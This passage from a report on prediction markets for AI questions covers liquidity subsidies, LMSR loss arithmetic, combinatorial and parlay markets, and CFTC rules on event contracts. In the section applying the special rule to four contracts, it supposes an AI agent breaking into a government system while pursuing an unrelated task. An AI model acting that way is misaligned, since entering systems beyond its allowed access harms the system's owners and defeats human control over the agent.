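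Private deals are harder on a CFTC-regulated exchange. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) advises exchanges to avoid hidden, one-off or preferential arrangements and to supervise outside firms that deliver incentives. A foundation that wanted to pay for liquidity on Kalshi would probably need a programme with published terms, open to any qualifying trader.

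### Two attempts to buy better AI questions

In 2023 the recipient of a small grant offered to subsidise Polymarket questions on AI, geopolitics and existential risk. US residents could not legally trade there, so a forecaster outside the US placed the orders, using a bot that imitated an automated market maker on the order book. The project put $6,040 into six markets.

| Question | How it came to be on Polymarket | Money supplied | Reported gain or loss |
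|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cuts the land bridge to Crimea | Requested by the project | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor | Requested, but likely to appear anyway | $1,210 | −$938 |
| North Korean nuclear test | Requested, but likely to appear anyway | $805 | −$454 |
| Military intervention in Niger | Requested by the project | $455 | −$28 |
| Russia and Ukraine declare a ceasefire | Requested by the project | $305 | −$41 |
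| GPT-4 has at least 500 billion parameters | Already open, with little liquidity | $305 | +$11 |

The GPT-4 question was the only one about AI. The organiser had particularly wanted a market on AI regulation, but Polymarket never opened one for the project. Polymarket was enthusiastic at first, but then began to favour questions that would resolve very soon and might go viral, and turned down some it had agreed to. Two other markets, on Libyan elections and an Iranian nuclear deal, had contracts created on the blockchain but never appeared on the site. The organiser thought a larger subsidy might have had more influence on Polymarket.

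The bot took part in $76,292 of trades, and the three markets that existed because of the project traded over $214,000 in total. The organiser calculated $17.37 of trading per dollar of liquidity by dividing the bot's trades by the $4,391 the project had lost. Dividing by the amount supplied instead gives $12.63 (own calculation). Neither figure measures how much people would have traded without the subsidy. Screenshots showed smaller spreads and deeper books after the bot started trading, but the project didn't test whether the prices were more accurate.

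About two-thirds of the loss came from the land-bridge question. The organiser concluded that automated market makers are useful for providing a continuous forecast during a fast-moving story, but lose heavily when prices shift. The organiser also concluded that a full-time trader offering large amounts at intervals would suit slower questions better.

An active Polymarket trader later proposed a different approach in a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. A donor could spend about $55,000 to add rewards of $30 a day to each of ten AI markets for six months. Polymarket had about 25 AI markets at the time, many on subjects such as chatbot rankings. The company was spending an average of $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, but only $5 a day on the market for whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

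The proposal argued that the best traders ignore thin markets because even a correct bet earns too little to justify the research. It also predicted that market makers would need relatively little compensation, because the probability of an important AI event a year away rarely changes much in a day. That assumption is plausible for slow technical progress but less so for laws, court rulings and product launches, where one announcement can settle the question. The author, who would have benefited as a trader, disclosed the conflict of interest and offered not to trade in the sponsored markets.

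There seems to be no public account of anyone funding the ten markets. Polymarket's later sponsorship scheme offers roughly the mechanism the proposal called for, but AI questions have to compete with more popular subjects. In April 2026, Struct's *Markets with Rewards* showed $2,404.50 in rewards and three sponsors on a single tennis match. The following month, 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* (2026) listed $1,000 a day for a question about a US–Iran peace deal.

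Each of the ten AI markets would have received $5,475. If that amount were instead the maximum loss of an LMSR market opening at 50%, it would pay for a liquidity parameter b of about $7,900. Traders would then have to spend about $1,760 to move the price to 60% (own calculation). Rewards don't guarantee that depth, and the sponsor spends the money even if trading adds no information to the price. The advantage of rewards is that professionals decide how to quote and take the trading losses themselves.

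### What people trade

The number of AI questions on Polymarket has grown since the proposal, reaching 345 active markets by one 2026 count. Such counts are rough, partly because Polymarket treats each possible answer to a question as a separate market. Labels are also unreliable. In April 2026, Orrery's *AI prediction markets* ranked a basketball game between the Detroit Pistons and the Orlando Magic as the day's most traded AI market.

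The volumes below come from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, and two sites that republish exchange data, PredictMarketCap and Solflare. The Solflare markets appear to be Kalshi's. The figures are from different dates, so they can only be compared by order of magnitude.

| Question | Volume | Date of figure | Source |
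|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Kalshi) | $8.1 million | August 2025 | PYMNTS |
| Perplexity acquired before 2027 | $2.4 million | March 2026 | PredictMarketCap |
| Top AI model in January 2026 | $1.12 million | January 2026 | Solflare |
| Claude 5 released by 31 March 2026 | $997,000 | March 2026 | PredictMarketCap |
| When OpenAI will achieve AGI | $507,000 | January 2026 | Solflare |
| Anthropic's valuation when it goes public | $319,000 | November 2026 | Polymarket |
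| US enacts an AI safety bill in 2025 | $110,000 | 2025 market | Struct |
| New York Times wins its lawsuit against OpenAI | $40,000 | January 2026 | Solflare |

The commercial questions attracted most of the money. Many are about which company or model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month, so traders get their money back quickly and can bet again. According to DeFi Rate, the December contracts depend on first place in the Arena text leaderboard, under specified settings. Leaderboard markets don't measure whether a model is safe, or even whether it is best at most tasks.

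The AI safety bill is the only question in the table about regulation. Its 499 traders made 2,432 transactions averaging $45, or roughly $110,000 in total (own calculation). Astral Codex Ten found $686,000 on a question about how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week. But the bill's volume was not unusually low for a serious question. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median volume of $82,000.

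Volume is also a poor guide to how precise the current price is. In early November 2026, Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that Anthropic's valuation would be between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Buying Yes cost 11.1 cents and buying No cost 96.8, so the bid for Yes was 3.2 cents. At those prices, traders who put the chance at 4% or at 10% would have had no reason to buy either side. Buying Yes on all eight possible answers, exactly one of which should pay a dollar, would have cost $1.14 (own calculation). In July, Orrery reported a 5-cent spread on an AI governance question priced at 16 cents.

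### Whether liquidity improves accuracy

A deeper market gives an informed trader more to gain from correcting a mistaken price, but it also makes that price more expensive to move. Polymarket pays market makers for quoting close to the current midpoint, even if that midpoint is wrong, so accuracy still depends on somebody doing the research and trading on it.

Rahman and colleagues list the relationship between market design and accuracy as an open research problem. Aldridge describes some of the closest evidence, from the Taiwan stock market. In 2020 the exchange stopped collecting orders into frequent auctions and began matching them continuously. Lee and colleagues found that liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while efficiency improved only marginally for large ones. An earlier study by Twu and Wang found better overall market quality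 but mixed effects on price efficiency after the exchange shortened the auction interval from 25 seconds to 5.

The 2020 result gives some reason to expect larger gains in neglected markets. But the change in Taiwan affected the speed of trading as well as liquidity, and stocks already had analysts and investors studying them, which an obscure question about AI governance may not. A sponsor could test the effect directly by choosing at random which of several hundred AI questions receive rewards and comparing the two groups' Brier scores. A large sample matters because with only ten sponsored markets, one or two surprising outcomes could decide the result.

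## Paying for many questions that resolve together

A sponsor who wanted to test liquidity on several hundred AI questions would have to pay for all of them at once. Under the LMSR with b = $100, a question that opens at 50% can cost her at most $69.31. She needs $69,315 for 1,000 such questions and $6.93 million for 100,000 (own calculations, as are the other worked figures below unless a source is named).

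These totals don't depend on whether the questions are related. What the sponsor owes traders in one market isn't affected by the other markets, so she has to add up the worst cases. If every market opens at 50% and trading reveals the answers, a Yes costs her as much as a No, so her total cost is the same whichever questions resolve together.

When questions open near 0% or 100%, one answer costs the sponsor far more than the other. Correlation between such questions doesn't change the maximum loss, but it may make the sponsor much more likely to come close to it.

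### The chance of a large loss

Suppose 1,000 questions open at 5%, which is also the true chance for each, and trading moves every price to the correct answer before the markets close. With the liquidity parameter b set to $100, the sponsor loses $299.57 on each question that resolves Yes and $5.13 on each that resolves No. Her expected total loss is $19,851. Her maximum loss, if every question resolves Yes, is $299,573.

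How far the total is likely to stray from $19,851 depends on the correlation. If the loss on each of N questions has variance σ², and ρ is the average pairwise correlation between those losses, the variance of the total is

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The variances of the individual questions add up to Nσ². Pairs of questions add another N(N − 1)ρσ², because each of the N questions has N − 1 partners and each partner adds ρσ². The standard deviation of the total, which measures its typical distance from the average, is the square root of the sum of these two terms. Here σ, the standard deviation for a single question, is $64.17.

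If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $2,029, and the sponsor can be 99% sure of losing less than about $25,000. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to $6,727. At a correlation of 0.3 it is about $35,200, and if all the questions resolve alike it is $64,170. Opening more questions at a correlation of 0.3 barely reduces the risk per question. The standard deviation per question is $35.19 with 1,000 questions and $35.15 with 100,000.

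### Causes that AI questions share

AI questions can resolve together for several reasons. If capabilities advance faster than forecasters expect, questions about benchmark scores, company revenue and automated research could all resolve Yes. One serious incident could bring investigations, hearings and new bills within months. A single law can also settle many questions at once. If the EU postponed enforcement of the AI Act, questions about the first fine, the first court appeal and the number of investigations would probably all resolve No.

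Adding questions that would resolve the other way gives a sponsor only limited protection, because her losses depend on how surprising the answers are, whichever way the questions are worded. For example, she could add a question about whether a developer will release its next model on schedule, and open it at 95%. If an incident delays the release, the question resolves No and costs her $299.57, the same as a Yes on one of the 5% questions.

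Even an accurate estimate of ρ is not enough to set a reserve. The table (own calculation) assumes that the 1,000 answers are independent except for the effect of one shared cause, such as a major incident, which may or may not occur. Every row has an expected loss of $19,851 and a correlation of 0.3.

| Chance of the shared cause | Chance of Yes on each question, with / without it | Typical total loss, with / without it | Reserve that is enough 99% of the time |
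|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.6% / 3.3% | $265,900 / $14,800 | $266,000 |
| 5% | 57.0% / 2.3% | $173,100 / $11,800 | $177,000 |
| 10% | 40.8% / 1.0% | $125,300 / $8,100 | $131,000 |

In the middle row, the sponsor loses less than she expected in 19 cases out of 20 and almost nine times as much in the other. She would learn little from several years of small losses about whether her reserve is large enough. It seems more useful to name the two or three events that could settle many of her questions and count how many each would settle.

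A sponsor who promises to pay every winning contract needs the full $299,573. If she has $100,000, she can open 333 of these questions with b = $100, or all 1,000 with b cut to about $33.

### Questions that belong in one market

Some of this money is wasted. Suppose a platform asks whether a regulator will ban a frontier model by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on up to 2036. If it runs ten separate markets that open at 50%, it can lose up to $693.15. But the ten questions have only 11 possible combinations of answers, because the first ban comes in one of the ten years or in none. With a joint market, a single market over all those combinations, the platform would lose at most b ln 11, or $239.79.

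Traders still get the same depth, since a bet on one deadline moves that deadline's price exactly as it would in a separate market with b = $100.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the separate markets, since nobody would open all ten deadlines at 50%. If each of the 11 outcomes is equally likely, the deadlines should open at 9%, 18%, 27% and so on. The separate markets then lose $541.84 on average, with a range of $334.51 to $887.45 depending on the year of the ban. The joint market loses $239.79 in every case.

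A joint market also keeps its prices consistent. If a trader raises the price of a ban by 2028 from 18% to 40%, the price of a ban by 2029 rises automatically from 27% to 47%. In separate markets, the 2029 price stays at 27%, even though a ban by 2028 is also a ban by 2029. Someone who knows nothing about regulators can then buy a little "Yes by 2029" at 27 cents and "No by 2028" at 60 cents, paying 87 cents for each pair, which is certain to return at least a dollar.

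Intrade, an Irish exchange, ran related contracts independently, so a contract on Mitt Romney sweeping the first five Republican primaries could trade above one on his winning Iowa, the first of them. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) give this example in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* and argue that a market should reward traders for information and leave such logical corrections to computers.

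Using a single market also saves money when a question has mutually exclusive answers. Polymarket's eight-answer question about Anthropic's valuation would cost a sponsor $301.42 as eight separate LMSR markets opening at one-eighth each, but $207.94 as a single market.

### The general saving

Many questions are related without being logically linked. For these, Hanson's entropy result gives the saving, again assuming correct opening probabilities and trading that reveals every answer. On average, separate markets lose b times the sum of the separate entropies, and a joint market loses b times the entropy of the combined outcome. If H stands for entropy and X₁ to X_N are the answers, the expected saving is

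b × [H(X₁) + … + H(X_N) − H(X₁, …, X_N)]

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the answers are independent.

Suppose one question asks whether a major AI incident will occur next year and another asks whether a regulator will suspend a model. Each event has a 10% chance, and the chance of both is 8%. Two separate markets with b = $100 lose a combined $65.02 on average. A joint market with the same b has four outcomes: both events (8%), only the incident (2%), only the suspension (2%) and neither (88%). It loses $47.10 on average.

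The difference of about $18 is the average amount the sponsor of separate markets pays for the same news the second time. If the incident happens, the chance of a suspension rises to 80%, but the separate suspension market still offers Yes contracts at 10 cents, and the sponsor loses $136.27 on average as traders raise the price. If there is no incident, the chance of a suspension falls to 2.2%, and the sponsor loses $4.76 on average as traders lower the price. Weighting these losses by the 10% and 90% chances of the two outcomes gives the $18. In the joint market, the price corrects automatically in both cases.

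The joint market costs the sponsor less than separate markets if both events occur ($252.57 instead of $460.52). It costs more if exactly one occurs ($391.20 instead of $240.79), because the sponsor has in effect bet that the two events go together.

She can only make that bet if she knows about the correlation before the market opens. If she opens the joint market with prices that treat the two events as independent, it loses exactly as much as the separate markets whatever happens, because traders earn the $18 by adding the correlation to its prices. Organisers often open joint markets this way. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, a commenter who seems to have spoken for one such project said that prices would usually reflect independence until a user added a correlation.

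When N yes-or-no questions are logically unrelated and open at 50%, a joint market saves nothing over separate ones. All 2^N combinations are possible and equally likely at the start, so the sponsor's maximum loss is b ln 2^N, which equals the total for N separate markets, N times b ln 2. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, credit Hanson with the point that a sponsor can let people trade on every combination of answers for no more than the price of the separate markets.

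Information about combinations costs more if the market closes early. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) derives the expected loss of a joint market that ends at well-informed probabilities before anyone knows the answers. For the incident and the suspension, with all four combinations opening at 25%, the formula gives $91.53. Two separate markets would lose $73.61 by the same point. The extra $18 pays for information about the correlation between the two events, which separate markets don't provide. That could be the most useful information for a policy analyst who wants to know whether an incident would lead to suspensions.

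### Too many combinations to price

Joint markets are rare mainly because their prices are hard to compute. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have over a billion combinations of answers, and 100 have about 10^30. Computing one exact LMSR price requires adding up the weights of all the combinations in which the contract pays.

Chen and colleagues showed that clever programming can't remove this problem in general, because exact LMSR pricing is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even if traders may bet only on pairs of events, such as "A and B" or "A or B". Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a series of trades, in which a trader buys a huge number of contracts on each condition in the puzzle. The combinations that satisfy every condition then outweigh all the others, and their number can be calculated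 from the prices. A fast way to compute the prices would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions, which computer scientists think is impossible for large puzzles of this kind.

A market maker can use approximate prices instead, but traders may exploit the errors and cause it a large or even infinite loss, according to the survey *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020). Yahoo used random sampling to set prices in Predictalot, a game about basketball and other tournaments that attracted thousands of fans. Dudík and colleagues write that the volatility of approximate prices makes the market maker's losses harder to control and spoils the experience for users.

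Their own design starts with separate markets for small groups of contracts, which are easy to price. A second program looks for contradictions between the groups and makes trades for the market maker that remove them, so the sponsor keeps money that would otherwise go to arbitrageurs. The program does not find every contradiction, but in tests on more than 300,000 probability judgments about the 2008 US presidential election, removing the ones it found improved how well the market combined information. In *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues describe a public market that used this method in 2012 and let people construct millions of different predictions.

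Dudík and colleagues also suggest giving each group a smaller b as the number of groups grows, which keeps the total loss below a fixed limit. But a smaller b also makes prices easier to move. If a sponsor spreads a maximum loss of $69.31 over 1,000 questions, each one has b = 10 cents, and a trader can move its price from 50% to 60% for about two cents.

Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, went further and removed every contradiction. They hoped real cases would be easier than the worst ones in Chen's proof, and used commercial-style optimisation software to find consistent prices. On bets from the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 2^63 possible outcomes, the method was fast enough to use and more accurate. However, a collection of AI questions usually lacks a tournament's fixed structure, which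 everyone knows in advance.

### SciCast

The nearest precedent for a large joint market on AI is SciCast, a public market on science and technology. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded both SciCast and its predecessor DAGGRE, which covered foreign events from 2011 to 2013. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) report in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that DAGGRE had about 100 open questions and 300 users a month. They planned for ten times as many of each on SciCast. DAGGRE had paid its users $3,000 a month, but the plan was to pay SciCast users nothing.

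Both markets stored their probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each question only to the few others it directly depends on. For 600 yes-or-no questions, a complete list of the possible combinations of answers would have about 10^180 entries. If each question directly depends on at most three others, the network needs no more than 4,800 numbers.

Users could trade on conditional probabilities. Suppose an expert on regulation thinks the market underestimates the chance of a fine after an incident, and raises it from 30% to 50%. With b = $100, she gains $51.08 if there is an incident and a fine, and loses $33.65 if there is an incident but no fine. If there is no incident, she neither gains nor loses money. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) points out that the LMSR is the only market scoring rule under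 which this trade leaves the price of the incident unchanged. The expert can therefore correct the chance of a fine without taking a position on how likely an incident is.

The designers also wanted traders to be able to reuse money. A trader might spend $7 on a contract that pays $10 if an event occurs and $3 on one that pays $10 if it doesn't. She is certain to get $10 back, but an ordinary market holds the money until the question resolves. To release it safely, the software has to find the combination of answers that would leave her with the least money. This is another hard computing problem when she has made hundreds of related bets.

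SciCast users could add a link between two questions they thought were related. Each new link required a minimum bet, which was larger for links that took more computing. That seems a sensible way to ration computing power, but a correlation enters the market only if someone notices it and is willing to make the bet. For a set of AI questions with one common cause, traders might have to add hundreds of links.

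Laskey and colleagues report that the software easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with over 10,000. This answers the objection that joint markets are too hard to compute, at least when the links between questions are fairly sparse. It does not show whether unpaid users supply enough good links to make the forecasts more accurate. SciCast is no longer running.

### Markets with a hidden cause

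When questions share a cause, it may be simpler to include that cause in the model. A latent variable, such as the underlying pace of AI progress, is something nobody observes directly but that affects many things people do observe. A latent-variable market includes this variable alongside the ordinary questions, so a trade on one question can change the estimate of the variable and, through it, the prices of all the others.

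The middle row of the earlier table describes a small model of this kind. The hidden cause has a 5% chance, and each of the 1,000 questions has one probability of Yes if the cause is present and another if it is absent. The market stores these 2,001 numbers. If one question resolves Yes, the chance of the hidden cause rises from 5% to 57%, and the prices of the other questions rise from 5% to 33%. After a second Yes, the remaining prices rise to 55%. Updating every price takes one pass through the list, so Chen's obstacle doesn't arise as long as traders bet on one question at a time.

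If the model is right, the joint market reduces the sponsor's expected loss from $19,851 to about $13,700. If the shared cause occurs, she typically loses $68,600 instead of $173,100. Her maximum loss is about $79,000, compared with $299,573 for separate markets. If the model is wrong and the questions are independent, the joint market loses about $21,100 on average, only 6% more than separate markets.

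Her maximum loss is so much smaller because the model already includes a realistic chance that many questions resolve Yes together. She must still choose the two probabilities for every question, and a model with a single cause would leave out other links between the questions.

Traders could also buy contracts on the hidden variable. Because nobody can observe it, the payout has to be calculated from how the ordinary questions resolve. Suppose a market starts with a 30% chance that AI progress is "fast" and has ten indicator questions, each with a 60% chance of resolving Yes if progress is fast and 10% if it isn't. If four indicators resolve Yes, Bayes' rule gives an 81% chance of fast progress, and the contract pays 81 cents. If only three do, it pays 24 cents. One disputed resolution can therefore change the payout by more than half a dollar. The payout also depends on the 60% and 10%,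 which are someone's assumptions, so traders have to account for the model's assumptions as well as how the indicators will resolve.

*ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden variables in a more limited way. In its simulations, each event has a hidden score that drifts up and down until a deadline, and a question resolves Yes if its score ends above a threshold. The scores are correlated, but traders bet only on the events, not the scores. The market maker stores one number for each event and one for each pair, and adjusts them after every trade, so it would need 500,500 numbers for 1,000 questions. The market maker's expected loss can grow with the square of the number of questions.

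Rana and colleagues argue that no market maker can avoid this growth when every pair might be correlated. Their argument can't apply to an exact joint LMSR, because its loss on N questions opening at 50% never exceeds N × b ln 2. However, nobody can compute its prices for that many questions. If most of the correlation between AI questions comes from a few causes, a model with a few hidden variables would have far less to learn than one that treats every pair separately.

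### Combos on Kalshi and Polymarket

Joint contracts became a large business in 2026 in a different form, the parlay, which pays only if every one of several events, called legs, turns out as stated. Kalshi introduced parlays as "combos" in late September 2025. Moshrefi and colleagues cite a report that parlays grew from under 3% of Kalshi's volume to about 22% in six months. Polymarket also had a combos section on its site by November 2026.

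On both exchanges, a trader in these products picks the legs and asks for a price, and outside market makers reply with quotes. Neither exchange runs a joint market behind the products. Moshrefi and colleagues attribute this arrangement to federal rules that bar the exchanges from taking a side in any trade.

Combos cover less than their number suggests. *On-Demand Combinatorial Event Markets on Kalshi* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that Kalshi users and systems created 7.6 million of them in one week of August 2026. The average combo had almost nine legs, drawn from 83,701 in total, but a few legs appeared so often that usage was as concentrated as if the combos had drawn equally on about 720 legs. Only 35% of the combos had any recorded volume or open positions when Nechepurenko retrieved the data.

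A parlay price is also a poor estimate of a joint probability. Among Kalshi markets of similar size, Rana and colleagues found an average spread of 11.9 cents for parlays and 5.1 cents for ordinary contracts. Some parlays were priced above one of their own legs, although a parlay can't be more likely to pay out than any of its legs. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that parlays on different games cost systematically more than the product of their legs' prices, and that the excess grew with the number of legs. Since separate games should be close to independent, most of that excess looks like a markup.

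Moshrefi and colleagues propose an automated market maker that would avoid much of the waste in pricing each parlay independently. It keeps a separate book for every combination that people trade, but starts each quote from the price that the smaller combinations imply. The sponsor then pays only for information that the smaller books lack. In a replay of Kalshi's trades on 83 basketball games with b = $10, independent books lost $174,050 on parlays, while the new design made $31.

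The replay assumes that people would have moved prices to the same levels under either design. The theoretical limits on the new design's losses assume that traders report honestly, and Moshrefi and colleagues warn that strategic traders might extract money repeatedly through cycles of trades. A foundation should probably wait until that problem is solved before putting a large subsidy into the new design.

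Parlays on Kalshi can combine bets from different categories, so an analyst could in principle request a price on an AI incident followed by a new law. She would divide that price by the price of the incident alone to get the chance of the law given the incident. If the incident contract costs 10 cents, a two-cent error in the parlay price changes her answer by 20 percentage points, and typical parlay spreads are several times wider than two cents.

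## Which AI questions platforms and the law admit

A parlay can combine only events that an exchange already lists, so an analyst can't get a price for an AI incident followed by a new law until the exchange has a question about each. Any user can add a question on Manifold, volunteers review each draft first on Metaculus, and staff choose the questions on Polymarket and Kalshi.

A Manifold user could open a question within minutes on whether an AI incident will kill at least 100 people in 2027, and moderators could object only once it was public. Metaculus's rule against questions on individual deaths would not stop it, because it names nobody, but a volunteer might worry that it rewards harm. That worry seems fairly weak on a site where a forecaster can win at most a share of a small prize, but it is stronger on an exchange where someone could buy thousands of dollars' worth of contracts.

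An exchange can also remove a market after it opens. In 2026, after criticism on social media, Polymarket took down a market on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). A sponsor who pays for liquidity on a frightening question therefore risks losing both the money and the market.

US law on event contracts applies to exchanges that register with the CFTC. Manifold uses play money and Metaculus has no trading, so neither has to register. Both can publish probabilities for questions that the law bars from Kalshi, but their forecasters have little or no money at stake.

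### Listing first, review later

A US exchange can list a contract without the CFTC's permission by certifying that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US futures and similar derivatives, and with the CFTC's regulations. Among other things, the contract must not be readily susceptible to manipulation. An exchange that wants certainty can ask for approval first.

Courts disagree about how much authority the CFTC has over these contracts. One federal appeals court found that sports contracts are probably "swaps", a type of derivative the CFTC regulates, while two others found that the contracts before them probably were not. The CFTC has proposed a rule that would count contracts on sports, politics, culture and weather as swaps. The event would only need to be one that could have financial, commercial or economic consequences, according to National Law Review's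 *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”*. A fine on an AI developer would easily meet that test.

The main limit on subject matter is the Act's "special rule", quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Under this rule, the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity unlawful under federal or state law, or a similar activity the CFTC has specified by regulation. The rule does not list AI.

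Most of the legal argument has been about the word "involve". In 2011 the CFTC adopted Regulation 40.11, which covers contracts that "involve, relate to, or reference" a listed activity, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*. In 2023 the agency used the rule to block Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, partly because many states prohibit betting on elections. A court ruled for Kalshi the next year, holding that the CFTC had read "gaming" and "unlawful activity" too broadly. The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, according to WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways From The CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

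That case also mattered for AI questions. Some states prohibit staking money on any uncertain event, so if the bet itself could count as the unlawful activity, the CFTC could have reviewed a contract on almost anything, including an AI company's revenue.

### What the CFTC proposed in June 2026

The CFTC accepted the court's approach in its 2026 proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. Under the proposal, a contract involves a listed activity only if something that happens within that activity determines how the contract settles. For example, a contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one on how much crude oil passes through the strait doesn't, even though a war could change that amount.

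The proposal was stricter about vague contracts. Suppose a contract pays if Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date. Assassination is one way this could happen, so the CFTC would treat the contract as involving assassination. The exchange could avoid this by limiting the contract to electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death.

The CFTC also interpreted terrorism to include cyberattacks that cause substantial destruction or disruption, if they involve an element of coercion or intimidation and have some connection to political or social groups or ideologies. Its example was a state-sponsored or politically motivated actor using a cyberattack to shut down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours.

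The proposed definition of gaming covers activities with rules that people typically take part in for recreation or to entertain others, and whose measurable outcomes depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. The CFTC gave the Nobel Prize as an example of what is not gaming, because judges evaluate the candidates' merit. Leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes look closer to a prize than to a football match, so the most heavily traded AI questions, which are about these leaderboards, are probably outside the special rule. A contract on an AI system's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad is less clear. Students compete there partly for enjoyment and the outcome depends on skill, but an AI company enters for other reasons.

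### The final rule

The CFTC approved the final version of its public-interest test for prediction markets on 4 December 2026. The test takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so early February 2027 at the earliest. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the CFTC first decides whether a contract involves a listed activity. If it does, the CFTC then decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, weighing benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information.

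The CFTC kept its view that "gaming" means the game itself and not the bet, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the CFTC confirmed in its final rule its view that the law does not allow the same scrutiny of markets on public contests such as elections.

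None of these three accounts mentions cyberattacks or vaguely worded contracts, so it is unclear whether the CFTC kept those parts of the proposal. If a reading of an AI contract relies on them, it is provisional.

A review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days. Under the June proposal, CFTC staff would send the exchange a statement of concerns by day 15, the exchange would answer by day 30, and staff could recommend a decision by day 60. If the commission issued no order by day 90, the contract would stay listed.

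Trading can continue while the CFTC reviews a contract. The CFTC can ask the exchange to suspend trading, but the proposal acknowledged that no law requires the exchange to agree. A contract on whether a model will be released this month could settle before the CFTC decided. One on an AI incident in the next three years would probably still be open, and traders would have to close their positions if the CFTC decided against it.

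The proposal also allowed the CFTC to review similar contracts together and prohibit them in one order. A sponsor with 50 questions about AI incidents could therefore lose them all at once.

Some critics think the CFTC is too close to the industry. Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the statute and burdening themselves with red tape. Senator Adam Schiff has said he will push Congress to strike down the final rule, though that would have to survive a presidential veto.

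### Four AI contracts

The table applies the special rule to four contracts. The readings are inferences from the CFTC's examples (own analysis), not decisions by the agency.

| The contract pays if | Likely position | Wording that would help | What that wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator fines an AI developer | Outside the special rule | None needed | Nothing |
| An AI agent breaks into a government system | Probably inside | A government agency formally reports such a break-in | Break-ins that no agency notices or reports |
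| An AI incident kills at least 100 people | Probably inside | Only accidents count | Terrorism, war and other deliberate killing with AI |
| Congress passes an AI bill | Outside the special rule | None needed | Nothing |

A contract on whether a regulator will impose a fine resembles one of the CFTC's own examples, a contract on whether Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, would be convicted by a given date. The fraud was unlawful, but the contract would settle on a court's judgment, which is a lawful act. A regulator's decision to impose a fine is also a lawful act, as is a vote on a bill.

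A small change in wording could undo this. A contract on whether a developer will *violate* a California AI law would settle on unlawful conduct. A contract on violating the EU AI Act might not fall into that category, because the special rule refers only to federal and state law.

The break-in is harder to classify. An AI agent that enters a government database while pursuing an unrelated task isn't trying to intimidate anyone, so "terrorism" describes it poorly. But the contract would also pay out if a hostile state had directed the agent. If the CFTC kept its approach to vague contracts, that possibility would be enough to bring the contract under the special rule.

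Unauthorised access to a US government computer is also generally a federal crime. It is unclear whether a break-in counts as unlawful activity if no person intended it, but the contract would pay out on intentional break-ins too. The CFTC's reading of cyberattacks may therefore matter little when the target is American, though it could matter more for a contract about a foreign government's system.

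An exchange could instead settle the contract on an official report. In a similar example from the CFTC, a contract on enhanced airport screening does not involve terrorism because it settles on an administrative decision. But the price of a contract that settles on a report would depend partly on how willing agencies are to report break-ins, and some incidents become known only after the deadline.

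Limiting the mass-casualty contract to accidents has a bigger drawback. Many people who worry about AI catastrophes fear that terrorists will use AI to build weapons, and this contract would pay nothing if that happened. A journalist who saw a price of 1% might still report it as the chance of an AI disaster. The limit may not fully solve the legal problem either, since a fatal accident can involve criminal negligence.

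A contract that falls under the special rule can still be legal. An exchange could argue that insurers would use the break-in contract to hedge, or that its price would warn the public. These arguments seem more promising for a contract on break-ins than for one on mass deaths, which would have similar benefits but look much worse.

The exchange may decide that arguing with the regulator isn't worth the expense. Under the Kalshi fee formula described earlier, a million contracts traded at 2 cents would bring in about $1,372 in fees (own calculation, ignoring rounding), less than a law firm would charge for 90 days of correspondence with a regulator.

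### The DEATH BETS Act

Congress may take the decision away from the CFTC. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would prohibit registered exchanges from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and death. Schiff introduced it in March with the Republican senator John Curtis. To become law, the bill must pass the House of Representatives before the session ends on 3 January 2027 and then get the president's approval. This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* points out that a future commission could not reverse a ban written into law.

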